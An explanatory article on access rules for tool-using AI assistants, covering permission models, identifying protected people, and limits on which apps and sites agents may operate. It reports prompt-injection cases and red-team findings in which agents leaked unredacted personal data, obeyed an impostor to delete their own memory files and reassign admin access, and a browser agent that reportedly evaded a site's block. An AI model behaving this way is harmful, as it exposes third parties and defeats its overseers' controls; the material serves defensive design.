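# Access rules on whom and what an AI assistant may act on

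## What an access rule for an AI assistant does

An access rule for an AI assistant permits or forbids certain actions by certain requesters on certain targets, sometimes only under certain conditions. "Line managers may read the leave records of their own staff through the assistant" and "nobody outside the payroll office may change a bank account number" are both access rules. Companies, hospitals and public bodies write such rules when they deploy an assistant, which is a language model with tools that let it send emails, move meetings and change records as well as answer questions. Those actions often affect people who took no part in the conversation.

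Access rules are one part of a deployed assistant's safety policy, the whole set of written or configured requirements that it must meet. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) sorts policies into six groups, which range from legal frameworks such as the GDPR, through limits on content and business logic (such as when a passenger may change a flight for free), to specifications for how a model answers sensitive questions. Access control falls in the group of traditional cybersecurity policies. The paper reserves the word "policy" for requirements that a machine can enforce once somebody has specified them. This excludes the law itself, since someone must first break a statute down into parts that software can check. Access rules are promising by that standard because whether a given account opened a given record is easier to settle than whether a reply was sycophantic.

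### From a sentence to a tool call

A language model produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it descriptions of tools, including each tool's name, purpose and inputs. If a user then types "Let Bob know I'm running late", the model can respond with a tool call, a structured request to run an operation. The call would contain the name `send_email`, Bob's address in an argument called `to` and a short message in an argument called `body`.

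Nothing has happened to Bob yet. "The model never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. Software around the model reads the request, runs the operation and hands back the result. OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks the cycle into five steps:

1. The application sends the model the user's prompt, together with the tools it could call.
2. The model returns a tool call.
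3. The application executes code, using the arguments in the call.
4. The application sends the output back to the model.
5. The model writes its final answer, or makes further calls.

The cycle can repeat many times for one request, and a single model response can contain several calls. A vague request like "sort out Thursday" may therefore lead to a dozen actions affecting a dozen people.

Access rules can be applied between step 2 and step 3, among other places, because software can inspect the call there before anything runs. The call is much easier to inspect than the sentence that prompted it. "Tell her it's off" names nobody, but the resulting call must include an address because the mail server needs one to deliver the message. Similarly, a call that changes a personnel record needs the record's number, and a call that books a meeting needs a list of invitees. The arguments usually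 show who is affected, and a program can read them without interpreting any prose.

However, a tool call does not always show whom the action will affect. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If a customer has just picked an order from a menu, the refund tool should take no order number, and ordinary code should supply it. The model's output would then contain an empty `submit_refund` call, so a check that reads only that output could not identify whose refund it is. Anthropic publishes general-purpose tools for running shell commands and for controlling a desktop or a browser. A call to one of these may contain a command or a mouse click, while the person affected appears only on the screen. Some tools, including web search, run on Anthropic's own servers, and the operation has normally finished by the time the developer's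 application sees the call. An email can also harm someone who is named in the body but not in the `to` field.

### Requester, action and target

Computer security had terms for access rules long before language models had tools. The standard account is *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It uses the terms *subject*, *operation* and *object* for the requester, the action and the target.

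The requester is usually a person, but it can be a program. Hu and colleagues write that, in general, a computer must perform every operation on behalf of some person or organisation with the authority for it. When an assistant sends an email, the requester is the employee who asked for it, so access ought to depend on that employee's authority. This requires the system to know who the employee is. Establishing identity is called authentication, and it is separate from access control, which takes the identity as given and determines what the employee may do.

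The guide lists many possible targets, including devices, files, records, tables, processes, programs and networks, but it does not list people. This kind of rule can cover a person only through things that represent them, such as a mailbox, a calendar, an account or a personnel record. Anyone who wants to put a person off limits has to find all of those things and make sure the rule covers each one.

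The simplest way to write access rules is to attach a list to each target, naming everyone who may use it and how. These access control lists quickly get tedious in a large organisation. Role-based access control (RBAC), which David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised in 1992, instead gives each user one or more roles, each with certain permissions. A new payroll clerk gets the "payroll clerk" role and all its permissions. According to NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, the model became an American national standard in 2004, and by 2010 it covered most users in enterprises of 500 or more.

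Attribute-based access control (ABAC) is more general. A rule can test any recorded characteristic of the requester or the target, as well as circumstances such as the time of day. A standard example, from NIST's *Attribute Based Access Control ABAC*, is a rule that all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients. "Nurse practitioner" and "cardiology" are attributes of the requester, and "medical records of heart patients" describes the target. The rule doesn't have to change when a new nurse practitioner joins the department. The NIST guide treats the older methods as special cases of ABAC, in which an access control list tests the attribute "identity" and a role-based system tests "role".

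The choice between roles and attributes affects how easily an organisation can protect one particular person. A role is a property of the requester, so with roles alone, an administrator who wants to shield one employee must go through every role and remove the permissions that cover her, or create new roles that exclude her. Hu and colleagues describe both drawbacks in general terms. When a requirement changes, it can be hard to find every place that needs an update, and having many ad hoc roles with few members is a known problem called "role explosion". With attributes, the administrator can mark the employee's records as protected and write one rule that checks for the mark.

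Research on language models and access control has often taken the requester's side of the problem. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, illustrate it with a clinician and an office clerk who ask a hospital's model for the same medical summary. The clinician should get it and the clerk should not. A model has no built-in notion of who is asking, they note, so somebody has to supply the role and the permissions that go with it. In their experiments, which use questions put to databases, the rule has an exact form. Let *T*ᵤ be the set of tables that user *u* may see, and *C*ᵤ(*t*) the columns that *u* may see in table *t*. A database query *y* complies if

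tab(*y*) ⊆ *T*ᵤ, and col(*y*, *t*) ⊆ *C*ᵤ(*t*) for every table *t* in tab(*y*),

where tab(*y*) is the set of tables that the query touches and col(*y*, *t*) the columns it touches in each. So a user who may see the table of students but not its email column gets no answer to a question about students' email addresses. It is a clean rule, and a program can check it without any judgement. But nothing in it depends on *whose* row the query returns. A clerk who may see the name column may see every name in it, including that of a student who has good reason to stay hidden.

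### Three questions under one name

When an organisation reports that it has "set up access rules" for its assistant, it may have answered any of three questions:

1. Who may use the assistant?
2. What may the assistant do for that requester?
3. Whom or what may it act on?

It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to all of them. ServiceNow, whose software runs internal workflows for large organisations, lets customers build AI agents (assistants that carry out tasks of several steps) and attach an access control list to each one. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* explains that this list determines who may start the agent, whether any signed-in user, users with certain roles, or the public, including guests. The list does not affect what the agent does once it is running, and ServiceNow says that assuming it does is a common source of confusion.

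What the agent can do depends on the identity it runs under. By default it runs as the person who started it and has that person's roles. The builder can instead assign it a dedicated "AI user" with fixed roles. These may be more powerful than the user's own, which lets the user trigger actions they could not carry out themselves. For agents that run as the user, the builder can also apply role filtering, which limits the agent to the user's roles that are on a list the builder sets. By leaving the administrator role off the list, the builder can let a system administrator ask an agent to summarise support tickets without giving it administrator powers.

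These settings partly restrict what an agent may act on. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*, which uses the older name "role masking" for role filtering, says that identity and role filtering together limit which records an agent can read or write. But that limit still depends on somebody's roles. If an agent runs with a role that may edit personnel records, none of the three settings marks one particular employee's record as off limits. ServiceNow's general access table, outside the agent builder, offers a stricter kind of rule that no other rule can override. An administrator could attach one to a sensitive resource, but it would still work by testing the identity of whoever invoked the agent.

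These problems are not unique to ServiceNow. Its settings address the first two questions carefully and the last one indirectly. That is reasonable if the concern is that employees will see or do things beyond their role, but much less helpful if the concern is what an employee with ordinary permissions might do to a particular colleague.

### Refusal training and prompt injection

Besides access rules, refusal training can also stop an assistant, by making the model decline harmful requests without consulting an outside list. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on harmful queries paired with refusals. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's models traditionally learned either to comply in full or to refuse outright, depending on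 the user's intent. With GPT-5, the company introduced a method that aims for the most helpful answer within safety limits.

This kind of training relies on what the model can see in the request and its context. "Email Dana the draft" looks harmless and nearly always is. If the company has forbidden it, the reason is in a personnel file that the model has never read.

Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody plants instructions in text the assistant will read, such as a web page or an incoming email, to make it do something the user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a real example from 2025, an email disguised as a follow-up on restructuring. It instructed the recipient's assistant to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and submit them to an outside site, and it worked half the time in testing. Zorz (2026), in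 *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that training models on more such attacks had left agents easier to hijack.

The victim of a prompt injection is typically a legitimate user with legitimate permissions. A rule that checks only who is making a request will let the planted instruction through, because the system attributes it to that user.

### An example: Dana Reyes

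In an invented example, a company gives its staff an assistant with email, calendar and personnel tools. One employee, Dana Reyes, has the account ID u-4821. An access rule bars colleagues from using the assistant to contact her, locate her or edit her records, and exempts only personnel case officers. She may have reported somebody for harassment, with the investigation still open. The rule works the same way whatever the reason, and need not include it.

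In the vocabulary above, the requester is anyone except a personnel case officer, the actions are contacting, locating and editing, and the target is u-4821. The rule applies only to the assistant, so a colleague can still email her directly or walk over to her desk. The company would need other measures to prevent that.

Now a salesman types: "Find a slot with Dana this week and send her the draft." He is allowed to use the assistant, and he may use its calendar and email tools, as he does all day. The model produces a calendar lookup and then an email. The lookup changes nothing in any system, yet it could tell him where Dana will be at ten on Thursday, which is why the rule has to cover reading as well as writing. If he had asked about anyone else in the building, both calls would be routine. If a case officer had typed the same sentence, they would be routine too. What sets the salesman's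 request apart is the combination of who he is and whom the calls affect, and a system that checks only his permissions will find nothing wrong. (His general permission to send email and the ban on contacting Dana both fit the second call, and the system needs a settled way to choose between them.)

There may also be another Dana Reyes, in the warehouse, whom anybody is welcome to email. The salesman's sentence would fit either of them.

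## How rules identify the people they protect

If two employees are named Dana Reyes, a rule that protects one of them needs a more exact identifier, such as the account ID u-4821. A company may also want to protect a whole department, or anyone under 18, but it rarely has a ready-made list of IDs for such groups.

### Six ways to refer to people

Each way of referring to people in a rule depends on data that somebody has to keep up to date.

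| Way of referring | Example | Data it needs | Goes out of date when |
|---|---|---|---|
| One identifier | u-4821 | A stable account ID | The person gets a new or second account |
| List | u-4821, u-5130, u-6022 | An ID for each person | Somebody should join or leave and nobody edits the list |
| Directory group | Everyone in "protected staff" | Group membership from the company directory | The directory changes before the assistant's copy does |
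| Attribute | Everyone in the legal department | A correct directory entry for each person | People change jobs and their entries do not |
| Relation | Only the requester's own record | The requester's identity and the owner of each record | A record changes hands |
| Description | Any minor | Dates of birth, or a judgement in each case | Birthdays pass or new facts emerge |

A rule that contains one identifier protects an account rather than a person. If the IT department gives Dana a new account when she changes jobs, the old rule stays in place but covers nobody. If a company reissues an email address to a new employee, that employee inherits rules meant for someone else. Redpanda, a data-streaming company whose platform runs AI agents, has had the same problem with the agents themselves, because its policies identify them by name. Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies* explains that deleting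 an agent also removes its original starting permissions, so that a later agent with the same name does not get them, but permissions that an administrator has edited remain.

An access list may need several entries for one person. OpenClaw is open-source software that connects a language model to chat services, files and other tools. In OpenClaw's *Discord access control*, a sample group of trusted users has separate entries for Discord and Telegram because an account on one service isn't linked to an account on the other.

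A rule that names a group relies on the company directory, which the personnel or IT department probably maintains already. One common problem is mismatched names. Redpanda matches groups by whatever label the directory supplies, and for people who write through Microsoft Teams this is a long object ID, so a rule that uses the group's readable name will not match them. Another common problem is delay. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, warns that changes to directory groups may take a few hours to reach its Cortex product, which copies them on a schedule. With a delay like that, a rule may not cover Dana until the afternoon if someone adds her to a protected group at nine in the morning. OpenClaw can avoid the delay for one kind of group, everyone who can currently see a given Discord channel. It checks the sender's access with Discord when a message arrives, and if the check fails to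 complete, it treats the sender as unauthorised.

Products differ in whether a rule can identify people by an attribute such as their department. CrowdStrike, another security company, sells a product called AIDR that checks requests to AI applications. CrowdStrike's *Access Rules* includes a rule that blocks every user whose department in Microsoft's directory is "Users". Redpanda's software rejects such a rule when an administrator tries to save it, and requires a group instead. A rule can also depend on an attribute of someone other than the requester, though few defaults in these products do. One that does is Anthropic's, which turns its Slack assistant off in any channel that includes a guest, even if the guest never addresses it.

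A rule can protect everyone without naming anybody if it refers to a relation between the requester and the resource. In Redpanda's policies, the condition `resource.created_by == principal` is true when the requester created the resource, and one of the company's examples uses it to forbid anyone but an agent's creator to change the agent. The rule automatically covers employees who join later. However, it works only if the system records the relation, and Redpanda records no creator for agents' login credentials or for conversation sessions. The creator may also not be the person the rule should protect. A personnel officer created Dana's record, so a rule that only Dana may read her own record needs a field for the employee whom the record concerns.

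Descriptions come most naturally to people who write policies, but they are the hardest to match to individuals. If the system holds dates of birth, "any minor" is an attribute, and a program can work out when it stops applying. Otherwise a person or a guard model (a separate model that judges requests) has to infer age from context, such as a mention of homework. "Anyone involved in an open investigation" is even harder to match, because it depends on a case file that the assistant should probably never see.

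### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

The rule about Dana effectively puts her on a forbidden list, and colleagues may use the assistant to contact anyone not on it. The company could instead have written a permitted list, allowing the sales team's assistant to email only the team and its registered customers. That would have protected Dana without naming her, as well as others the company had not thought to protect.

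Permitted lists can block too much, sometimes by accident. When an administrator has listed no channels for a Discord server, OpenClaw's bot can work in every channel it can see. Adding a single channel turns the setting into a permitted list, and the bot stops responding in all the others. OpenClaw's documentation warns that this surprises people who only wanted to give one channel special settings. They find out quickly, whereas a name missing from a forbidden list produces no error message, and the company may learn of the omission only after somebody has contacted the person.

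Lists of permissions and lists of prohibitions also behave differently as they grow. Redpanda's policies can refer to a group of actions, such as every "get" action, which expands whenever the company adds a new type of resource. An administrator who permits such a group must specify a resource type, because the permission would otherwise expand without notice in the next release. Prohibitions need no such limit because "a growing deny widens in the safe direction". Likewise, adding ten employees to a forbidden group reduces what the assistant can do, while adding them to a permitted group exposes ten more people to it.

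If the software confuses two people, a permitted list may let a stranger in, while a forbidden list may shut out someone who shares a listed person's name. A forbidden list also fails whenever the software does not recognise a listed person, so it has to cover every form in which that person might appear, whereas a permitted list can require one exact form.

A forbidden list may itself be sensitive, particularly if the people on it have complained of harassment. When a Redpanda policy blocks a request, the error message can include the policy's ID. If an administrator named the policy "protect-dana-reyes", the message could reveal to the salesman that the policy protects Dana Reyes, which he should not know.

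### From a name to an account

Checking whether two account IDs match is trivial. Most of the work and most of the errors come earlier, when the software turns the words of a request into an account ID. It has to find the reference to a person, normalise it, resolve it to an account and expand any groups.

A reference to a person is easy to find when it is in a labelled field, such as the `to` argument of an email call. CrowdStrike identifies the requester from two fields, a user ID and a user name. Some applications send neither, so a rule about a particular user has nothing to match. CrowdStrike announced that its AIDR product now records the user ID in such cases as "unknown" (Lapine, 2026). People who appear only in the text are harder to find. CrowdStrike's detectors can flag names, email addresses and phone numbers, and an administrator can also write a pattern for a specific name.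 The company's example pattern catches several spellings of a competitor's name.

Normalising removes differences that should not matter, such as spacing. CrowdStrike turns spaces into underscores before it compares a request with groups that an administrator has created in the product, so "Jeffrey Goines" matches "Jeffrey_Goines". Normalising is dangerous when it removes a difference that matters. OpenClaw used to compare simplified forms of Discord names, and GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4* (2026) records that different users' names could simplify to the same text. A stranger could therefore match another user's entry on a permitted list. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.22.

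CrowdStrike identifies the requester differently depending on where the group comes from. If an administrator created the group in the product, the software compares the group's members with the user ID and user name in the request and accepts a match on either. If the user comes from a company directory (Microsoft's Entra ID or Active Directory), the software compares the same two values with each directory user's email address, user principal name (a sign-in name that usually looks like an email address) and user ID. It takes the first match and looks up that person's groups or department.

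Checking several fields helps when one application sends an email address and another sends an ID, but it also gives a wrong value more chances to match. If an application fills in the user name from a profile that employees can edit, an employee could get into or out of a group by editing the profile. Taking the first match also produces an answer even when two people fit.

All this matching identifies the requester. CrowdStrike's group and directory conditions describe the user who sends a request, so they cannot test whether the recipient of an email belongs to a protected group. For a person who is only mentioned, the administrator has to match patterns in the text instead. A check on targets would need to look up every recipient, invitee and record in a similar way. Even then, a journalist or an employee's former partner is not in the company directory and can be identified only by email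 addresses and phone numbers, which are easy to replace.

The software has to expand groups on the target's side too. Suppose the salesman asks the assistant to send his draft to everyone invited to Thursday's review. The tool call contains only the address `thursday-review`, not Dana's. The software has to fetch the members of that mailing list, and of any list inside it, before it compares them with the rule. A shared calendar or a chat channel raises the same problem, because the call specifies where a message is going but not who will read it.

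### Nicknames, namesakes and indirect descriptions

Checking account IDs avoids many of the errors that come from checking wording. A pattern for "Dana Reyes" misses her if the salesman writes "Dee" or misspells her surname, and it blocks a harmless email if he means another employee with the same name. The finished call contains an address, so a check on that address can tell the two employees apart.

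That still relies on the model to choose the right address, and it may not. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on OpenClaw and let twenty AI researchers try to break them over two weeks. Each agent had an owner, an email account, access to Discord and its own virtual machine, with no restrictions on which tools it could use. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. At the start, the team told the agents to send each lab member a greeting but gave them only the members' names. Some agents could not find the right address, and the researchers had to correct them. An ID check does not catch this kind of mistake, so if the model picks the wrong Dana, the salesman's draft still goes to the warehouse.

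An indirect description may not contain a name. To act on "the woman who complained about Mark", the assistant would have to search emails or personnel files. The salesman could learn who she is from the search results before there is any message to block, so the software would have to apply the rule to searches and their results.

In one *Agents of Chaos* case, an agent refused an outsider's direct request for the Social Security number in an email from its owner's mailbox. When the outsider asked for the whole email, the agent sent it with the number, bank details and medical information unredacted. In another case, a researcher asked an agent to arrange a meeting with its owner. The agent became suspicious and refused, but disclosed the owner's private email address. Both agents recognised the request they were supposed to refuse but missed the same harm in a different form.

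Shapira and colleagues looked for failures and did not try to estimate how often they happen. Even so, a single success with another wording is enough to show that refusing one wording of a request does not protect the information.

### An impostor in a new channel

An agent can also misidentify the person making a request. In the eighth case of *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and stopped cooperating with that account. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to the owner's and tried again.

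The impersonation failed in the same channel because a Discord user ID stays the same when the display name changes, and Ash noticed that the researcher's ID did not match the owner's. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the owner's name, Ash accepted them as the owner. It could not see the earlier conversation there, and it judged by the display name and the tone of the messages. On the researcher's instructions, Ash deleted the files that held its memory and configuration. The researcher also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access.

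The agent had checked the ID once, but nothing required it to do so every time. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's standing instructions so that it can compare IDs in any channel. They say this gets harder when an agent works across several services, some of which may offer no stable ID. The check would also still be a rule in the prompt, so it would work only when the model follows it.

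Using ordinary software to make the comparison helps only if the software compares the right thing. According to the US government's vulnerability database, NVD (2026), versions of OpenClaw before 2026.5.7 checked Discord users against a permitted list by display name. Anyone with a Discord account could gain access by adopting a name on the list. This was a programming error that involved no judgement by a model, but it had the same cause as Ash's mistake. OpenClaw now turns name matching off by default, and the setting to re-enable it is called `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`. Its security audit also warns administrators about any entry that uses a name.

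### The names ChatGPT would not write

In the best-known attempt to block particular people by name, ChatGPT broke off the conversation whenever a blocked name came up. Users discovered the problem in late November 2024 with the name "David Mayer." 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same problem with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard and Jonathan Turley of George Washington University. Users soon found three more names: Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; David Faber, a CNBC news anchor; and Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert.

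Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the failures to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. The names caused no problems in OpenAI's developer API, so the filter was part of the ChatGPT product. Users saw an error message and, as Entrepreneur described, could not type another prompt. They could only regenerate the response, which produced the same error.

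Hood was probably the first person on the list. ChatGPT had claimed that he had been found guilty in a bribery case involving a banknote printing company where he once worked. According to Fortune (2023), his lawyers said he had reported the bribes. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica first noticed the block on his name a few months later.

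Some of the other names fit this pattern. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Scorza had written about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* concluded that the company had apparently responded by blocking his name. But Zittrain had made no such request and did not know why he was on the list, and nobody found a reason for blocking Faber's name. ChatGPT would still discuss Mark Walters, although he had sued OpenAI for defamation.

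An OpenAI spokesman told The New York Times for *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) that ChatGPT might withhold certain information about people to protect their privacy, and that the company did not comment on individual cases. OpenAI did say that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. It lifted that block in early December, but the other five names still produced errors.

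Many people are named David Mayer, and the filter could not tell them apart. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list with a David Mayer on it. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reported that one user changed their name in ChatGPT to David Mayer, and the chatbot then refused to acknowledge it. The block also did not clearly benefit the people it may have been meant to protect. Turley complained that the program had first accused him falsely and then, in effect, erased him. A filter on a name removes true statements along with false ones, and outsiders could use it to interrupt other people's sessions.

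Treating a name as if it identified only one person had already caused more serious problems for David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used his name as an alias. According to The New York Times, the professor's family said that he had travel plans thwarted, payments frozen and academic correspondence blocked until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not say whether his case was related to ChatGPT's block, and no public evidence connects them.

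OpenAI now has a procedure for protecting particular information about a particular person. Under its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's responses if it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. Applicants have to prove their identity, link to the conversations in question and explain their objection. OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, case by case. The factors include whether the person has a public role, how old and how sensitive the information is, and whether the person was a child at the time. OpenAI may decline the request, and an approved removal does not affect other websites or search engines.

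Proof of identity shows who is applying, but the help page does not explain how ChatGPT then distinguishes the applicant from other people with the same name when it writes an answer. The 2024 filter could not make that distinction.

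## How rules limit which applications and websites an assistant may operate

Applications and websites are easier to name in a rule than people, because a company has fewer of them and two websites can't share an address. But one application can have several names. The salesman's assistant might send email through a tool connected to the company's mail server, through the webmail page in a browser, or by opening the mail program on his desktop and clicking its buttons. A rule has to name the mail service differently for each route, and blocking one leaves the other two open.

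### Tools, web origins and windows

A connector offers an application's functions to the assistant as tools. Many connectors are servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other software. A rule can name the whole server or one of its tools. The software that passes on a call has both names, so it can check whether they match the rule exactly. But a tool's name doesn't guarantee what the tool does. For example, Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* lists `execute` as a sample tool name, and that name could cover almost any action.

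In a browser, rules usually identify a site by its web origin, which consists of the protocol, host name and port. `https://mail.example.com` and `https://hr.example.com` are different origins, even if one company runs both. The browser works out the origin from the address it has connected to, so a fake login page cannot acquire a bank's origin by copying its logo. Origins therefore identify sites fairly reliably, but they are a less reliable guide to who wrote the content. A page can embed frames from other origins, such as advertisements, and a shop's own origin may carry reviews by thousands of strangers, any of whom could plant a prompt injection.

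Names are least reliable when the assistant works through the screen. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* gives the Claude model 17 tools for this, including `screenshot`, `left_click` and `type`. A click call contains a screen position but no application name, so other software has to work out which program's window is at that position. Even the right program name may reveal little, because a browser can show any website and a terminal, which runs typed commands, can start nearly any program on the computer.

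### From seeing to submitting

Permission to use an application can have several levels. An assistant might be allowed only to see a window, or also to read its contents, click, type, or submit something, such as a message or an order. Products usually combine some of these levels, and permission for one action can be enough to perform another. For example, an assistant that is allowed to click can send a message if a draft is already open. Reading can also disclose private data, because a web address can contain such data and the site receives it as soon as the browser requests the page.

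Google Cloud's rules can distinguish reading from making changes. For ordinary web services, a rule can test the type of request, such as `get` or `delete`. For tools on an MCP server, it can test labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. The MCP standard treats these labels as hints. If a developer wrongly marks a tool as read-only, a rule that permits only read-only tools will still let it make changes.

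### Chrome's limits on websites

Browsers have long enforced a "same-origin policy", which stops a page from one origin from reading content that belongs to another. A malicious page therefore can't read the webmail in the next tab. An AI agent in the browser can undermine this protection if it can see both tabs. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) note that there may be good reason to allow this, since a user might ask for a summary that draws on several sites. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, they examined seven browsers with built-in agents and found widely differing limits. In the least restrictive ones, a malicious site that succeeded at prompt injection could use the agent to steal content from other origins.

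Google's design for its Gemini agent in Chrome addresses this risk. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two sets of origins that Chrome keeps for each session. The agent may read content from "read-only" origins, and it may also click and type on "read-writable" ones. To collect ingredients from a recipe site and fill a basket at a grocer's, for instance, it needs to write only to the grocer's site. The design works as follows:

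1. A planning model, which reads web pages and chooses the next step, proposes the origins it needs.
2. A separate gating function decides which of them are relevant to the user's task. It never sees web content, so nobody can plant instructions for it on a page.
3. Chrome withholds content from all other origins, including frames inside a page that the agent may otherwise read.
4. A guard model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It sees only a description of the action and can veto it.
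5. Chrome asks the user before certain sensitive steps.

An agent that falls for a prompt injection can then pass data only to the writable origins. When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome also allows only known public addresses, to stop the model from hiding private data in one. The first version Google launched tracked only the writable set, so it limited where the agent could act but did not yet apply step 3's limits on what the agent could read.

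The confirmations in step 5 rely on different kinds of check. Chrome checks sites against a fixed list of banking, medical and other sensitive sites, and asks the user before the agent opens one. It also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, which the model has no access to. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker writes more cautiously that the agent "will try to pause". It may miss some of these actions, because software has to recognise them on any website instead of looking them up on a list.

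Users don't write the two sets of origins, but an employer can set outer limits. According to Google Cloud, administrators decide whether eligible staff get the feature. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* names a setting for permitted addresses, `GeminiActOnWebAllowedForURLs`. Google tests its defences against automatically generated malicious sites and measures the share of attacks that succeed. Parker's post explains the reasoning behind the design but gives no figures for how often it fails. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach of these boundaries.

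### Claude's permissions on the desktop

Claude can operate programs on a user's own computer, and Anthropic warns that no sandbox (a sealed environment that would contain mistakes) separates it from them. Claude asks for permission before it uses each application. According to Panaversity's *Computer Use*, a course page on the feature, the user can allow the application for the current session or deny it. What Claude may then do depends on the type of application, and the user cannot raise or lower the level:

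| Level | What Claude can do | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| View only | See the application in screenshots | Browsers, trading platforms |
| Click only | Click and scroll, but not type | Terminals, programs for writing code |
| Full control | Click, type, drag and use keyboard shortcuts | Everything else |

The strictest limits apply to programs that Claude could use to get around the other limits. If it could type in a terminal, it could run commands that affect applications the user never approved. If it could click in a browser, approval for the browser would cover every website where the user was logged in.

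Anthropic's help page lists investment, trading and cryptocurrency applications as blocked by default, and users can add others to a blocklist. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, instead puts trading platforms at the view-only level. Some applications trigger an extra warning because they can affect so much, such as System Settings, which can change how the whole computer works. Anthropic lets the user decide whether to approve these applications. Application names can also be confusing. On a Mac, a user who wants Claude to click something on the desktop has to approve Finder, the program that manages files.

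A desktop mail program falls under "everything else", so once the salesman approves it, Claude has full control and can write to anyone the salesman can. The levels limit Claude's access to his trading account more tightly than its ability to contact his colleagues.

### Google Cloud's rules for agents

In Google Cloud's system, an administrator writes the rules, and a checkpoint called Agent Gateway applies them when an agent contacts a tool, a website or another agent. Each rule names one or more agents, allows or denies access, and contains a condition that describes the destination. Google's example is a customer support agent that may read support tickets but may not delete or update records in the customer database. If an allow rule and a deny rule both match, the deny rule takes precedence.

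Agents prove their identity to the gateway with a digital certificate, so another program cannot impersonate an approved agent just by using its name. Organisations can also register destinations, and a rule then refers to an exact registered name. If an organisation keeps separate registries by region, a rule about registered destinations covers only those in its registry's region.

A rule for an unregistered destination has to test the host name and path, and the administrator can choose an exact or partial comparison. Partial comparisons are risky because a rule that allows any host ending in `example.com` also allows `notexample.com`, which a stranger could own. Google recommends specific tool names and paths over wildcards. It also advises administrators to start in "dry-run" mode in a test environment to check what a rule would do before the gateway blocks anything.

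These rules check which agent is calling, not which employee gave it the task, so the rule about Dana applies equally to the salesman and a personnel case officer if they use the same agent. The conditions that Google lists for MCP tools cover the server, the tool and its labels, but not the arguments, so a rule can't depend on who will receive an email. Administrators can partly work around this for some web services. If a personnel system puts the employee's ID in the path, as in `/staff/u-4821`, an administrator could protect that record by denying the path.

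### Permission to use email covers every recipient

All three systems can block an assistant from an entire application, which is sometimes the best way to protect people. If the sales team never needs the personnel system, the company can block their assistant from using it. This protects everyone's records, including Dana's, without requiring a list of vulnerable employees.

Email is different because the salesman needs it all day. If the company permits `send_email`, he can use the assistant to email Dana as well as any customer. If the company blocks the tool, he can't use the assistant to email anyone. *About agent access policies*, from Glean, whose software searches company data and runs agents, gives an example with the same all-or-nothing effect. An administrator stops interns from using tools that send email or post to the chat service Slack, and leaves the rule's condition blank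 so that it matches every call. To make the rule depend on the recipient, the administrator would have to add a condition on the call's arguments.

Finer levels of access help less than one might expect. View-only access to a calendar still shows where Dana will be on Thursday. A company could let the assistant write drafts but not send them. This would at least leave sending to a person, but the salesman would be the one doing it.

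Confirmations have the same weakness. Chrome asks the user before it sends a message, so the user can catch a wrong address or an email that a prompt injection caused. But the salesman wants his draft to reach Dana and doesn't know that the company forbids it, so he will click "yes" and the confirmation won't protect Dana.

### When the website objects: Amazon v. Perplexity

A website's owner may object to an assistant operating there even when a user or employer has permitted it. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, have been in court over this since November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an "Assistant" that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there at the customer's request, but Amazon has not agreed to this.

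In a letter to Perplexity, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) complained that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome, although Amazon requires AI agents to identify themselves. He wrote that when Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025, Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that bypassed the block. Kaba also argued that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery option, and that its vulnerability to prompt injection put customers' data at risk.

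Perplexity replied that an assistant like this has "exactly the same permissions you have" and acts only for its user, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*. Perplexity also called Amazon's threat "a bully tactic" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

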